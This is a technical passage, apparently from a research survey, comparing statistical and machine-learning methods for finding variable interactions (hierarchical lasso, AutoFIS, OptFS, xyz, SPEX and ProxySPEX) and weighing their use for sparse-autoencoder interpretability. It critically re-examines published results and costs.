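Chen, Li and Wang (2020), in *An Easy-to-Implement Hierarchical Standardization for Variable Selection Under Strong Heredity Constraint*, measured how many main effects the lasso keeps. They simulated ten independent variables, three to five of which had main effects. The squares of those variables and all interactions among them also affected the outcome. With 200 training cases, the lasso kept on average only 27 to 54 percent of the required main effects, depending on the setting. Another table in the paper gives 35 to 72 percent for what seems to be the same quantity.

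Noise probably explains much of this loss. Every true main effect had a coefficient of 1, and in the two worst settings the noise had a standard deviation of 16, so the standard error of a main effect was about $16/\sqrt{200} = 1.1$, larger than the effect itself. In the first setting, where main effects and interactions had equal coefficients, the lasso found 66 percent of the main effects and 53 percent of the interactions. The simulation therefore shows that the lasso drops weak main effects even when their interactions are in the model, but it doesn't show that the lasso favors interactions over main effects of the same size.

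### Strong and weak hierarchy

The hierarchy rule forbids such models. In its two versions,

$$\text{strong: } \theta_{jk}\neq0 \Rightarrow \beta_j\neq0 \text{ and } \beta_k\neq0, \qquad \text{weak: } \theta_{jk}\neq0 \Rightarrow \beta_j\neq0 \text{ or } \beta_k\neq0.$$

Part of the case for the rule is that the zero point of most variables is arbitrary. Suppose $y = \theta xz$, where $z$ is a temperature in Celsius. In Fahrenheit, $z = (z' - 32)/1.8$, so the same model becomes

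$$y = \frac{\theta}{1.8}\,xz' - \frac{32\,\theta}{1.8}\,x$$

and $x$ now has a main effect, although nothing in the world has changed. Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez (2026), in *Inherited Local Shrinkage for Adaptive Functional Form Discovery*, cite a proof by Peixoto that polynomial regressions are unaffected by such recoding if and only if they satisfy strong hierarchy.

Chen and colleagues use the same algebra to enforce the rule with an ordinary lasso. They center the variables, multiply them, fit the lasso, and convert the result back to the original units, which gives both variables in every selected product a main effect. Prediction error in the first setting barely changed (72.1 instead of 72.0), but the converted model included about 80 percent of the irrelevant main effects, compared with 23 percent for the ordinary lasso. A main effect in a hierarchical model may therefore result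 only from the choice of units.

The argument from arbitrary zero points is weak for SAE features, because a strength of zero means the feature is inactive.

Bien and colleagues also point out that hierarchical models need fewer measurements for the same number of coefficients. A model with four main effects and the six interactions among them has ten coefficients but requires measuring only four variables. Ten interactions between separate pairs would require measuring twenty. This matters when each variable is a medical test. An SAE computes all of its features anyway, so hierarchy would only reduce the number of features a researcher has to name and check.

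The remaining argument concerns statistical power. The statistician David Cox observed in 1984 that large main effects are more likely to have appreciable interactions, so it makes sense to look there first. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 113 published experiments that supports this. An interaction between two variables was significant in 33 percent of cases when both main effects were significant, 4.5 percent when only one was, and 0.48 percent when neither was.

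These rates make the rule look safer than it would be with many variables. Suppose they held for 100 variables, of which 10 had main effects. The 45 pairs with two main effects would contain about 15 interactions, the 900 pairs with one would contain about 41, and the 4,005 pairs with none would contain about 19. Strong hierarchy would exclude four fifths of the interactions, and weak hierarchy would exclude a quarter. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, the pairs with no main effects could easily contain most of the interactions.

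### Interactions without main effects

The usual counterexample to the rule is the exclusive or, where $y$ is 1 if exactly one of $x$ and $z$ is 1. If $x$ and $z$ are independent and each is 1 half of the time, the average of $y$ is the same whether $x$ is 0 or 1, and the same holds for $z$. Neither variable alone helps predict $y$, but together they determine it. A procedure that looks for main effects first would discard both variables.

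Whether this happens depends on how often the variables are 1. If $x$ and $z$ are independent and $z$ is 1 with probability $p$, changing $x$ from 0 to 1 changes the average of $y$ by $1 - 2p$ for an exclusive or and by $p$ for a logical AND. If 64 of an SAE's 16,384 features are active at a time, $p$ averages about 0.004 across features.

| Average effect of $x$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.004$ |
|---|---|---|
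| Exclusive or | 0 | 0.99 |
| Logical AND | 0.5 | 0.004 |

For SAE features, the difficult case is therefore the AND, because a rare conjunction has almost no main effects. An exclusive or of two rare features has large ones, since each feature nearly always occurs without the other. The negation circuit in the bilinear language model was roughly a rare conjunction. Interactions between parts of a prompt often follow the hierarchy rule in language models, but an interaction-aware dictionary is supposed to find conjunctions like this one.

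### The hierarchical lasso

Bien and colleagues build the rule into the fitting procedure. Let $\Theta$ be the symmetric table of interactions, $\Theta_j$ its row for variable $j$, and $\|\Theta_j\|_1$ the sum of the absolute values in that row. The most direct way to enforce strong hierarchy is to require

$$\|\Theta_j\|_1 \le |\beta_j| \quad\text{for every } j$$

so that a variable without a main effect cannot have interactions. The main effect also limits how large the interactions can be in total. In the invented "latte" example, star had a main effect of 0.5, so its interaction with coffee could be at most 0.5 instead of 4.5.

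This constraint also makes the problem non-convex, which means that a fitting procedure can get stuck in a solution that is not the best one. Bien and colleagues therefore split each main effect into two nonnegative parts, $\beta_j = \beta_j^+ - \beta_j^-$, and solve

$$\min\; q(\beta_0,\beta^+-\beta^-,\Theta)+\lambda\sum_j(\beta_j^++\beta_j^-)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Theta\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Theta_j\|_1\le\beta_j^++\beta_j^-$$

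where $q$ is half the squared error, as in the plain lasso. Now star can have parts of 2.5 and 2.0. Their difference is still 0.5, but their sum is 4.5, which is enough for the whole interaction. The price is a higher penalty, since the two parts cost $4.5\lambda$ instead of $0.5\lambda$. A strong interaction can thus enter the model despite a weak main effect, but it needs more evidence than in the plain lasso.

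The solution has almost the same form as the plain lasso's. If the constraint binds for neither variable, the shrinkage is the same as in the lasso. Otherwise, the procedure shrinks the main effects by less than $\lambda$ and the interaction by more. For weak hierarchy, Bien and colleagues drop the requirement that $\Theta$ be symmetric, so an interaction can count toward just one of its variables' constraints.

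The fitted model provably satisfies the hierarchy rule with probability one. Because this is a property of the method, the presence of main effects alongside every selected interaction is not evidence that the data are hierarchical.

A simulation compared the methods on 100 cases with 30 variables under four kinds of true model. When the true model was hierarchical, the hierarchical methods predicted best. When only variables without main effects interacted, the hierarchical lasso surprisingly predicted better than the all-pairs lasso. The all-pairs lasso found more of the correct interactions, but it missed main effects among the 435 pairwise products, and main effects made up three quarters of the signal. When the true model contained only interactions, the all-pairs lasso predicted best and found the most correct interactions. When it contained only main effects, the hierarchical methods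 predicted better than the all-pairs ones, but models without interactions did at least as well as the hierarchical methods.

The second result matters most for interpretability, because the method with the better predictions had the worse list of interactions.

Bien and colleagues also tested a common stepwise procedure, which adds one term at a time and considers an interaction only after both of its main effects are in the model. In the two cases that violated hierarchy, this procedure did about as badly as a model with main effects alone. The hierarchical lasso did much better because it chooses main effects and interactions together.

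The advantage was modest on real data. Bien and colleagues predicted resistance to six HIV drugs from mutations at more than 200 sites. For five of the drugs, the weak hierarchical lasso usually had a lower error than the all-pairs lasso when both used the same number of sites. With no limit on the number of sites, no method was consistently best, and for several drugs a model without interactions seemed best.

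### Group penalties and inherited shrinkage

Lim and Hastie (2013), in *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization*, get strong hierarchy from a different penalty. Their method, glinternet, gives each main effect a second copy that belongs to the interaction. For two variables, and leaving out constants for the number of categories, the penalty is

$$\lambda\Big(|\alpha_1|+|\alpha_2|+\sqrt{\tilde\alpha_1^2+\tilde\alpha_2^2+\alpha_{12}^2}\Big)$$

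and the main effect of variable 1 is $\alpha_1+\tilde\alpha_1$. The square root treats its three coefficients as a group, so they are either all zero or, in practice, all nonzero. An interaction therefore always brings both main effects with it.

Lim and Hastie prove that for categorical variables this is the same as giving every combination of categories its own coefficient and penalizing the whole table of coefficients as one group. The row and column averages of the table are the extra main effects. For large problems, glinternet first screens the variables to shorten the list of candidates.

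Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez put the rule into a Bayesian model. Each coefficient has a prior distribution centered on zero, with a scale $\lambda$ (a different quantity from the lasso's penalty) that determines how far from zero it is likely to be. The scale of an interaction may not exceed the smaller of its two variables' scales:

$$\lambda_{jk}\le\min(\lambda_j,\lambda_k)$$

If the data do not support a variable, all of its interactions shrink with it. The same inequality extends to third-order terms, whose parents are the pairs they contain, without new tuning parameters for each order. Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez report predictions competitive with those of existing hierarchical methods. Because their rule limits scales rather than coefficients, strong evidence for an interaction can raise the scales of its parents even if their main effects are small.

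Echarghaoui and Tibshirani make hierarchy optional. For each pair of variables, they regress the outcome on the two variables and their product. They sort the products' p-values from smallest to largest, keep the pairs before the largest gap, and fit a type of lasso to the main effects and these pairs. They recommend one version of the method when main effects are likely to be present, and another that ignores hierarchy when main effects may be absent. On data for one HIV drug, with 69 mutation sites (2,346 pairs), both versions selected the same four interactions.

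One of the two rules for finding the gap always keeps at least one pair, even if the data contain no interactions. The other can return an empty list, which makes it the safer choice for interpretability.

### A gate for each pair of fields

Recommender engineers have a counterpart to the lasso in AutoFIS, a method from Huawei. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *AutoFIS*, multiply each interaction in a factorization machine by a trainable gate:

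$$\hat y = \langle w,x\rangle+\sum_{i<j}\alpha_{ij}\,\langle e_i,e_j\rangle$$

Each gate is for a pair of fields, such as user and advertiser, not for a particular user and advertiser. The vector $e_i$ is the embedding of field $i$'s value in the current case. There are only 276 gates for the dataset with 24 fields and 741 for the one with 39.

In the search stage, Liu and colleagues train the gates and embeddings together, using an optimizer for the gates that sets many of them to exactly zero. In the second stage, they remove the interactions whose gates are zero and retrain the model, keeping the remaining $\alpha_{ij}$ as ordinary weights.

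Without rescaling, the value of a gate $\alpha_{ij}$ would mean little, because halving it and doubling the inner product gives the same prediction. Liu and colleagues therefore rescale every inner product to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This raised the correlation between gates from different random starting values from 0.65 to 0.86.

The table shows results for a plain FM and DeepFM, which adds an ordinary neural network. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random clicked item above a random unclicked one. Prediction time is for two million cases.

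| Model and dataset | AUC, all pairs | AUC, selected | Pairs kept | Training (minutes) | Prediction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM, Avazu | 0.7793 | 0.7831 | 29% | 3 → 6 | 0.51 → 0.23 |
| FM, Criteo | 0.7909 | 0.7974 | 51% | 11 → 23 | 0.74 → 0.48 |
| DeepFM, Avazu | 0.7836 | 0.7852 | 24% | 6 → 11 | 0.76 → 0.48 |
| DeepFM, Criteo | 0.7991 | 0.8009 | 28% | 16 → 33 | 1.17 → 0.69 |

Selection roughly doubles the training time but makes predictions faster and slightly more accurate. The speedup is larger for third-order interactions. On Avazu, prediction took 5.70 seconds for an FM with all triples and 0.33 seconds for one with 2 percent of them, which also had a higher AUC. In a ten-day live test in Huawei's app store, DeepFM with selection raised the click-through rate by 20.3 percent. When both groups of users had the same model, their click-through rates stayed within 8 percent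 of each other.

As a control, Liu and colleagues kept the same number of pairs at random. On Criteo, this raised the FM's AUC from 0.7909 to 0.7940, while the pairs chosen by AutoFIS, without the rescaling and the gate weights in retraining, raised it to 0.7946. Most of the gain on Criteo therefore came from having fewer interactions, whichever they were. On Avazu the choice did matter, since random pairs lowered the AUC to 0.7781 and the chosen ones raised it to 0.7811. So a better score after pruning is weak evidence that the remaining interactions are real, unless random pruning does clearly worse.

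### Gates for single variables

Gates for fields are coarse, since a field may contain a million users. Gates for pairs of individual values would be far too many, about $10^{12}$ for a million values. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Feature Set for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, solve this in a method called OptFS by building each pair's gate from two single gates:

$$g_{ij}=g_i\,g_j$$

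During training, the gates are smooth functions that gradually approach 0 or 1. An interaction stays in the model only if both of its variables do, which is a simple form of strong hierarchy. But if both variables stay, their interaction must stay too, so the method cannot remove a useless interaction between two useful variables.

On Criteo with DeepFM, OptFS kept 4 percent of the variables and raised the AUC from 0.8089 to 0.8100. On Avazu it kept 87 percent and raised the AUC from 0.7901 to 0.7946. The Avazu gain seems to come from how the model was retrained, because OptFS starts retraining from weights it saved during the search. When Lyu and colleagues started from random values instead, the same selection scored 0.7873, which is lower than with no selection. The other two models they tested on Avazu also lost their gains.

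Lyu and colleagues also report that selections transfer poorly between models. With the variables selected for another model, DeepFM scored 0.7873 or 0.7872 on Avazu. But it scored the same with its own selection and random starting values, so the starting values may explain this result too. Liu and colleagues had found that pairs selected with an FM worked about as well as all pairs in a different model.

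When Lyu and colleagues reran AutoFIS, it improved the FM's AUC by 0.0008 on Criteo and 0.0005 on Avazu, compared with 0.0065 and 0.0038 in the original paper. The two papers prepared the data differently, but on Avazu their FM without selection (0.7838) scored higher than the original paper's FM with selection (0.7831). Removing interactions may mainly help models that are not already well regularized.

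### Factorization machines with exact zeros

Sparsity penalties can also act on an FM's embeddings. Atarashi and colleagues show that earlier penalties of this kind tend to keep nearly all pairs or none. Barring coincidence, the inner product of two embeddings is exactly zero only if they share no nonzero coordinate. If each of 30 coordinates is independently zero with probability one half, this happens for about one pair in 5,600. Setting a whole embedding to zero does produce exact zeros, but it removes all of that variable's interactions at once.

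Their own penalty follows from an upper bound on the total size of the pair weights:

$$\sum_{i<j}|\langle v_i,v_j\rangle|\;\le\;\frac12\sum_f\Big(\sum_i|v_{i,f}|\Big)^2$$

Squaring the sum for each coordinate $f$ penalizes every pair of variables that both use $f$. This pushes variables that do not interact onto different coordinates, and the computation needed for the penalty grows only linearly with the number of variables.

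In simulations with 100 variables, 80 of them in eight groups whose members interacted with each other, only this method could recover the correct set of interacting pairs. With 200 cases, it recovered them exactly in about 80 percent of datasets. These conditions were favorable, because the groups form a low-rank pattern and Atarashi and colleagues had tuned the penalty on similar data with known interactions.

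On a dataset of movie ratings, the plain FM used all 3,483,480 pairs and had an error of 0.917. The new penalty reduced the number of pairs to 186,600, with an error of 0.918. With only about 1,000 pairs, the error was 0.930. A second penalty, which removes whole variables, had the lowest error, 0.916, with 7,264 pairs. That is about the number of pairs among 121 variables, so finding the right variables and keeping all their interactions was enough for predicting ratings.

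Exact zeros do not remove the limit on rank, which thousands of unrelated compounds would still exceed.

### Sparse gates in a dictionary

A dictionary could combine these ideas by adding an explicit list of pairs to the decoder of an SAE:

$$\hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i z_i d_i+\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\alpha_{ij}\,z_i z_j\,e_{ij}$$

Here $P$ is a list of candidate pairs, $e_{ij}$ is a direction for each pair, and a lasso penalty on the gates $\alpha_{ij}$ sets most of them to zero. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking a gate and lengthening its direction. AutoFIS solves this problem by rescaling.

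Co-activation provides the first condition for $P$, since a pair that rarely or never co-activates has too little data. The hierarchy rule could provide a second condition, but not in its usual form. Every feature in an SAE has its own direction and therefore a main effect on the reconstruction, so strong hierarchy always holds and excludes no pairs. A researcher would have to require that each feature be useful by some measure, such as how much the error rises without it. Using a feature's separate effect on the model's output would be risky, because this would exclude the conjunctions of rare features.

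OptFS's product gates would need only one parameter per feature, but keeping 1,000 useful features would also keep all 499,500 of their pairs. Giving each pair its own gate is more selective but takes more parameters. In GPT-2 Small, each pair needs 769 parameters, so the number that PolySAE adds would be enough for 894 pairs. Including 10,000 pairs would make the SAE about 31 percent larger.

Such a pair is almost a dictionary entry for a compound. It needs half as many parameters as an ordinary feature because it has no encoder row, and it records which two features make up the compound. But, like PolySAE's decoder, it cannot distinguish "Starbucks" from a film star's coffee if both produce the same code.

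The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs impose a different kind of hierarchy. They encourage general features to come before specific ones, but do not require a compound's parts to be active when the compound is.

The advantage of a sparse list over low rank is that a person can check it. PolySAE gives almost every pair of features some interaction, including pairs that never occurred together in training, whereas a sparse list gives pairs without data no weight. Sparse gates would do worse on regular patterns such as word endings, where low rank can apply what it learned from common words to rare ones. A decoder could use a few low-rank terms for these patterns and a sparse list for the exceptions.

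If a pair is missing from the list, its absence would still be hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that AutoFIS rejected many pairs that predicted clicks well on their own, probably because the selected pairs contained the same information. Dictionaries often have several features for similar concepts. If "doctor" and "physician" both interact with "prescription", the penalty may keep one pair and close the gate of the other, and a different random start could reverse the choice.

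## Finding interactions without testing every pair

A decoder with sparse gates needs a list of candidate pairs, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million possible pairs. Geneticists search even larger sets, and statisticians have developed methods for them that avoid testing every pair. More recent methods search for interactions in a language model by masking parts of its input. All these methods save work by assuming something about the interactions, so they can miss interactions that don't fit the assumption.

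### What screening by main effects misses

The most common shortcut is to look for main effects first, then test only pairs of variables that have them. With 1,000 variables there are 499,500 pairs, but keeping the 50 with the strongest main effects leaves 1,225.

This shortcut fails for the exclusive or, and recoding the variables does not help. *The xyz algorithm for fast interaction search in high-dimensional data* (Thanei, Meinshausen and Shah, 2016) shows why. If the variables equal 1 or −1, the exclusive or is $Y = X_1X_2$. If we add 1 to every variable, the same outcome in terms of the new variables is $Y = 1 - X_1 - X_2 + X_1X_2$. This model satisfies the hierarchy rule, but the two variables are just as hard to find. So a search by main effects can fail even when the model obeys the rule.

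### The xyz algorithm

The xyz algorithm searches all pairs without computing a product for each. Suppose again that the outcome and all variables equal 1 or −1. The strength $\gamma$ of a pair is the share of cases in which $Y = X_jX_k$. It is 1 for a perfect interaction and about 0.5 for an unrelated pair if both values are equally common. Since $X_j^2 = 1$, multiplying both sides of $Y = X_jX_k$ by $X_j$ gives $YX_j = X_k$. The algorithm therefore computes $Z_j = YX_j$ for every variable and looks for nearly identical columns $Z_j$ and $X_k$.

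| Case | $Y$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $Z_1 = YX_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Here $Z_1$ agrees with $X_2$ in all four cases and with $X_3$ in two. Identical columns are easy to find, because sorting puts them next to each other. To find columns that are only nearly identical, the algorithm works in rounds:

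1. Pick $M$ cases at random and ignore the rest.
2. Sort the shortened columns and note every $Z_j$ and $X_k$ that match exactly.
3. Compute the strength of these pairs on all cases and keep the strong ones.
4. Repeat with new random cases, for $L$ rounds in total.

A pair of strength $\gamma$ passes step 2 with probability $\gamma^M$, so the chance of finding it in at least one round is $1-(1-\gamma^M)^L$.

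Thanei and colleagues applied xyz to data on 859 hospital patients and 687,253 genetic variants, which form about $2.4\times10^{11}$ pairs. With $M = 21$, a pair of strength 0.85 passes a given round with probability 0.033, and a pair of strength 0.55 with probability 0.0000035. After 100 rounds, the chance of missing the stronger pair is between 3 and 4 percent. The search took 280 seconds on one processor core. But on the original data, xyz was only slightly better than testing random pairs for the same time. Its advantage was large when the researchers planted a strong interaction in the data.

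The saving depends on this gap between the strongest pairs and the rest. The run time for finding a pair of strength $\gamma$ grows roughly as $Np^{\,1+\log\gamma/\log\gamma_0}$ for $N$ cases and $p$ variables, where $\gamma_0$ is a level that few pairs exceed. With $\gamma_0 = 0.55$, the exponent of $p$ is about 1.2 for a pair of strength 0.9, 1.6 for 0.7, and 1.85 for 0.6, compared with 2 for an exhaustive search.

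Dictionary features have no such gap in this coding. If each feature is active on 0.4 percent of tokens, two features are both inactive on about 99 percent of tokens, so the product $X_jX_k$ is 1 on nearly all tokens for almost every pair. For outcomes that take values other than 1 and −1, Thanei and colleagues sample cases with probability proportional to the size of the outcome. This would help if the outcome were large mainly on tokens where the interacting features are active.

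### The kernel interaction trick

Agrawal, Trippe and colleagues (2019), in *The Kernel Interaction Trick*, start from a Bayesian regression with a coefficient for every variable and every pair. They avoid storing these coefficients by working with similarities between cases. For two cases $x$ and $\tilde x$,

$$(1+x^\top\tilde x)^2 = 1 + 2\sum_i x_i\tilde x_i + \sum_i x_i^2\tilde x_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j\,\tilde x_i\tilde x_j$$

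The right side compares the two cases on every product of two variables, but the left side takes only $p$ multiplications. This is the same algebra that makes factorization machines fast. The similarities of all cases form an $N\times N$ table, from which standard formulas give the fitted regression function $g$ and its uncertainty. To get a single interaction, one evaluates $g$ at four artificial cases:

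$$\theta_{ij} = g(e_i+e_j)-g(e_i)-g(e_j)+g(0)$$

where $e_i$ has variable $i$ at 1 and all others at 0. This is the contrast from the "latte" table. (The theorem in the paper uses $-e_i$ in place of the zero case, and the weights printed there leave variable $i$'s squared term in the result.)

Each interaction takes the same short time to compute, but there are still about $p^2/2$ of them. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compute only those between variables with selected main effects. Like screening, this misses interactions involving a variable whose main effect was not selected. Their prior also ties the typical size of an interaction to the product of its two variables' scales.

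In exchange, the method reports few false interactions. In one test, Agrawal and colleagues added 200 columns of random noise to six real variables that predict a car's fuel economy. Their method selected only one interaction, between weight and horsepower. The all-pairs lasso selected 78 interactions with noise variables, and the hierarchical lasso selected 38. In another test, with ten true interactions among strongly correlated variables, each of the three methods found three. Agrawal and colleagues' method added no false ones, while the all-pairs lasso added 21 and the hierarchical lasso 18.

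The time per sampling step is $pN^2 + N^3$, so the trick suits data with many variables and few cases. *The SKIM-FA Kernel* (Agrawal and Broderick, 2021) extends it to nonlinear effects, again in time linear in the number of variables. Dictionaries have the opposite kind of data. Even a sample of 10,000 tokens needs a table of 100 million similarities, and the average pair of features would co-activate only 0.15 times in it.

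### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search within a single prompt. They replace some of its words or sentences with a placeholder, run the language model, and record one number, such as the score for "positive" when the model classifies a film review. A prompt with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ possible masks, and SPEX describes the model's output on all of them as

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

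Here $m$ marks each input with a 0 or a 1 depending on whether it is masked, $k$ runs over all sets of inputs, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts the inputs in $k$ that have a 1. The coefficients $F(k)$ are the Fourier transform of $f$. There are $2^n$ of them too, so the method assumes that only a few are large and that each of those involves few inputs.

SPEX first draws $b$ random masks and runs the model on all $2^b$ combinations of them. A fast transform turns the outputs into $2^b$ sums, and every coefficient belongs to exactly one sum. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums will contain just one large coefficient.

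SPEX then works out which inputs that coefficient belongs to. It repeats the same runs with a fixed group of inputs flipped from masked to unmasked or the reverse. This changes the sign of $F(k)$ if the group contains an odd number of the inputs in $k$. Suppose a sum contains the coefficient for "never" and "fails" in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Flipping "never" changes its sign, but flipping "acting", or "never" and "fails" together, does not. Flipping one word at a time would identify the pair after $n$ repetitions. SPEX instead takes its groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, and needs only about $5\log_2 n$ repetitions. The decoder can also correct a few wrong signs caused by smaller coefficients in the same sum.

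SPEX does all of this with three separate sets of masks. When it identifies a coefficient in one sum, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums that contain it in the other sets. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX repeats the procedure until it finds no new coefficients.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, puts the number of model runs needed for 100 inputs and interactions up to order five at about 20,000. With $b = 8$, the setting in Kang and colleagues' main experiments, the number is 31,488. With $b = 4$ it falls to 1,968, but there are then far fewer sums to separate the coefficients. An exhaustive search would have to consider 79 million sets of up to five inputs.

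On film reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX explained 87 percent of the variation in the model's output across random masks. LIME, a common method that doesn't model interactions, explained 66 percent. On questions about texts of 32 to 63 sentences, SPEX explained 57 percent, slightly less than the 59 percent explained by a regression that included every pair. The main advantage of SPEX is that it works on prompts too long for such a regression.

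*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also supports the assumption of few large interactions, reporting that most interactions in language models are close to zero. It mentions a related method that searches for product terms directly, with complexity $nK\log n$ for $K$ large interactions. Kang and colleagues, some of whom developed that method, write that it fails in practice because it amplifies small errors in the outputs.

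### Boosted trees as a stand-in

ProxySPEX replaces the decoding with an approximation of the language model that takes little compute to run. Butler and colleagues draw $\alpha\,n\log_2 n$ random masks, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8, and run the language model on each. For 100 inputs, this is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs. They then train gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it, to predict the outputs.

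The Fourier coefficients of a tree follow directly from its splits. If a split on "never" leads to the values $v_L$ and $v_R$, the constant is $(v_L+v_R)/2$ and the coefficient of "never" is $(v_L-v_R)/2$. Repeating this from the bottom of the tree to the top gives coefficients for sets of inputs that occur on the same path. Butler and colleagues keep only the largest coefficients and can re-estimate them with a regression. On film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients predicted the outputs as well as the full set.

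ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster for a small sentiment classifier and five times faster for an image-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

The coefficients describe the trees, which may differ from the model. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them back. This correction often helped for pairs, but it could add more noise than it removed for higher orders. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$ for interactions of order $k$. Their method, which omits the correction where it would make the estimates worse, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. It also extracts interactions from deep trees much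 faster.

### Are large interactions built from smaller ones?

Trees find an interaction step by step, so they work best if some part of it already has an effect. To test whether this condition holds, Butler and colleagues took the sets of inputs with the largest coefficients for a prompt, removed one input at a time from each set, and checked whether the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80 percent of the smaller sets did.

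The figure overstates the evidence, which comes from 20 samples of film reviews and image captions. Butler and colleagues also increased the number of runs until SPEX explained more than 90 percent of the variation, so the result covers only outputs that a sparse set of coefficients describes well. The average also includes single inputs, whose only smaller set is the constant. In the paper's example, the largest coefficients are the constant, input 1, input 2, and the pair of inputs 1 and 3. The rate is 87.5 percent even though input 3 is not on the list.

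A larger problem is that Fourier coefficients are not product terms. Suppose a pure conjunction gives a score of 4 if two inputs are both present and 0 otherwise. Written as a product term, it has no main effects, but its Fourier coefficients are 1 for the constant, −1 for each input and 1 for the pair. In general, a pure conjunction of any order gives every subset of its inputs a coefficient of the same magnitude. We would therefore expect a high rate from conjunctions alone, even if no input had any effect by itself.

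This also explains why trees can find such conjunctions. Random masks keep each input about half of the time, so each member of a pair often occurs with the other and has a clear average effect. This is not true of conjunctions of rare features in ordinary text. Trees also fail on interactions whose smaller subsets of inputs have no effect of their own. They performed poorly in a simulation where the output depended only on the parities of ten random sets of five inputs.

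### Interactions between attention heads

The same search works on parts of the model itself. Butler and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about American history. They took three layers at a time (96 attention heads) and switched off random subsets of the heads 5,000 times, measuring the share of 120 questions the model answered correctly. One group of layers took about two and a half hours on one H100 GPU.

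They then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to remove. On 111 other questions, the pruned models were more accurate than those chosen by a lasso without interactions or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions, particularly those within the same layer, also made up a larger share of the effects in the last three layers than in the first three.

Part of this may come from the experiment's design. After switching heads off, Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the remaining heads in that layer to compensate. Removing one head therefore strengthens the others in its layer, which creates an interaction even if the heads work independently. They did this in every layer, so the scaling alone does not explain the increase with depth.

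### The costs compared

The table gives orders of magnitude for time and memory, without constant factors. In the upper part, $N$ is the number of recorded cases and $p$ is the number of variables. In the lower part, $n$ is the number of inputs in one prompt and $R$ is the number of model runs.

| Method | Time | Memory | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every pair | $Np^2$ | $Np+p^2$ | $N$ |
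| Factorization machine, embeddings of length $k$ | $Npk$ per pass | $Np+pk$ | $N$ |
| Screening that keeps $s$ main effects | $Np+Ns^2$ | $Np+s^2$ | $N$ |
| xyz | $Np^{\,1+\log\gamma/\log\gamma_0}$ | $Np$ | $N$ |
| Kernel interaction trick | $pN^2+N^3$ per step | $Np+N^2$ | $N$ |
| **One prompt** | | | |
| Mask every pair | $n^2$ | $n^2$ | $1+n+n(n-1)/2$ |
| SPEX, $K$ large coefficients up to order $d$ | $Kdn\log n$ | $nR$ | about $15\cdot2^b\log_2 n$ |
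| ProxySPEX, $T$ trees of depth $D$ | $TDnR+T4^D$ | $nR+T4^D$ | $\alpha\,n\log_2 n$ |

The methods in the upper part need only one model run per case, to record the data. Those in the lower part need new runs for every prompt, and for a large model these runs take most of the time.

### From 64 features to a whole dictionary

Suppose a researcher wants the interactions among the 64 features active on one token. Removing each feature and each pair takes 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 runs. ProxySPEX would take 768 to 3,072, and SPEX with $b = 8$ would take 27,648. For pairs, testing every one therefore takes about as many runs as ProxySPEX and far fewer than SPEX, though it measures each interaction only with all the other features present. Both search methods need fewer runs once triples are included, since removing every triple as well brings the total to 43,745. Removing every combination of up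 to five features would take 8.3 million runs.

Searching all 16,384 features at once with masks makes little sense, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Artificially activating half of the dictionary would produce activation vectors unlike any the model has processed. The researcher would have to search token by token instead.

Each token covers 2,016 pairs, so covering all 134 million takes at least 66,573 tokens. If all features were equally common, seeing each pair 20 times on average would take about 1.3 million tokens. At 3,072 runs per token, that is 4.1 billion runs, which would take 47 days at an assumed 1,000 runs per second. This might be feasible for GPT-2 Small, but not for a large model, and pairs of rare features would still be missing.

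Searching recorded data takes much less computation, because the codes are mostly zeros. To test every pair against one outcome, such as the score for a particular word, a program only has to multiply the features that are active together. For the 300 million tokens that Koromilas and colleagues used with GPT-2 Small, this takes about $6\times10^{11}$ multiplications, compared with $4\times10^{16}$ if the zeros were included. The running totals for all pairs fit into half a gigabyte. An exhaustive search is therefore practical at this size, without xyz or screening. It can only show that the outcome differs when two features are active together. Removing the features tests more directly whether they cause the difference, so the search could supply a short list of candidates for those more compute-intensive runs.

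### Why local interactions do not add up

Recommender engineers have tried to build a global list of interactions from many local searches. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, took 1,000 cases from a model that predicts ad clicks. They altered each case 6,000 times, searched for interactions in the model's predictions, and counted how often each one recurred. The process took less than an hour.

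This worked because they searched for interactions between 39 fields, such as user and advertiser. Every case has a value for every field, so each of the 741 pairs had 1,000 chances to appear. Dictionary features are more like the dataset's 998,960 individual values, most of which are absent from any given case. An average pair of features would co-activate 0.015 times in 1,000 tokens. A simple count would therefore mostly rank pairs by how often they co-activate. Dividing by the number of co-activations would correct for this, but for many pairs that number is zero or one.

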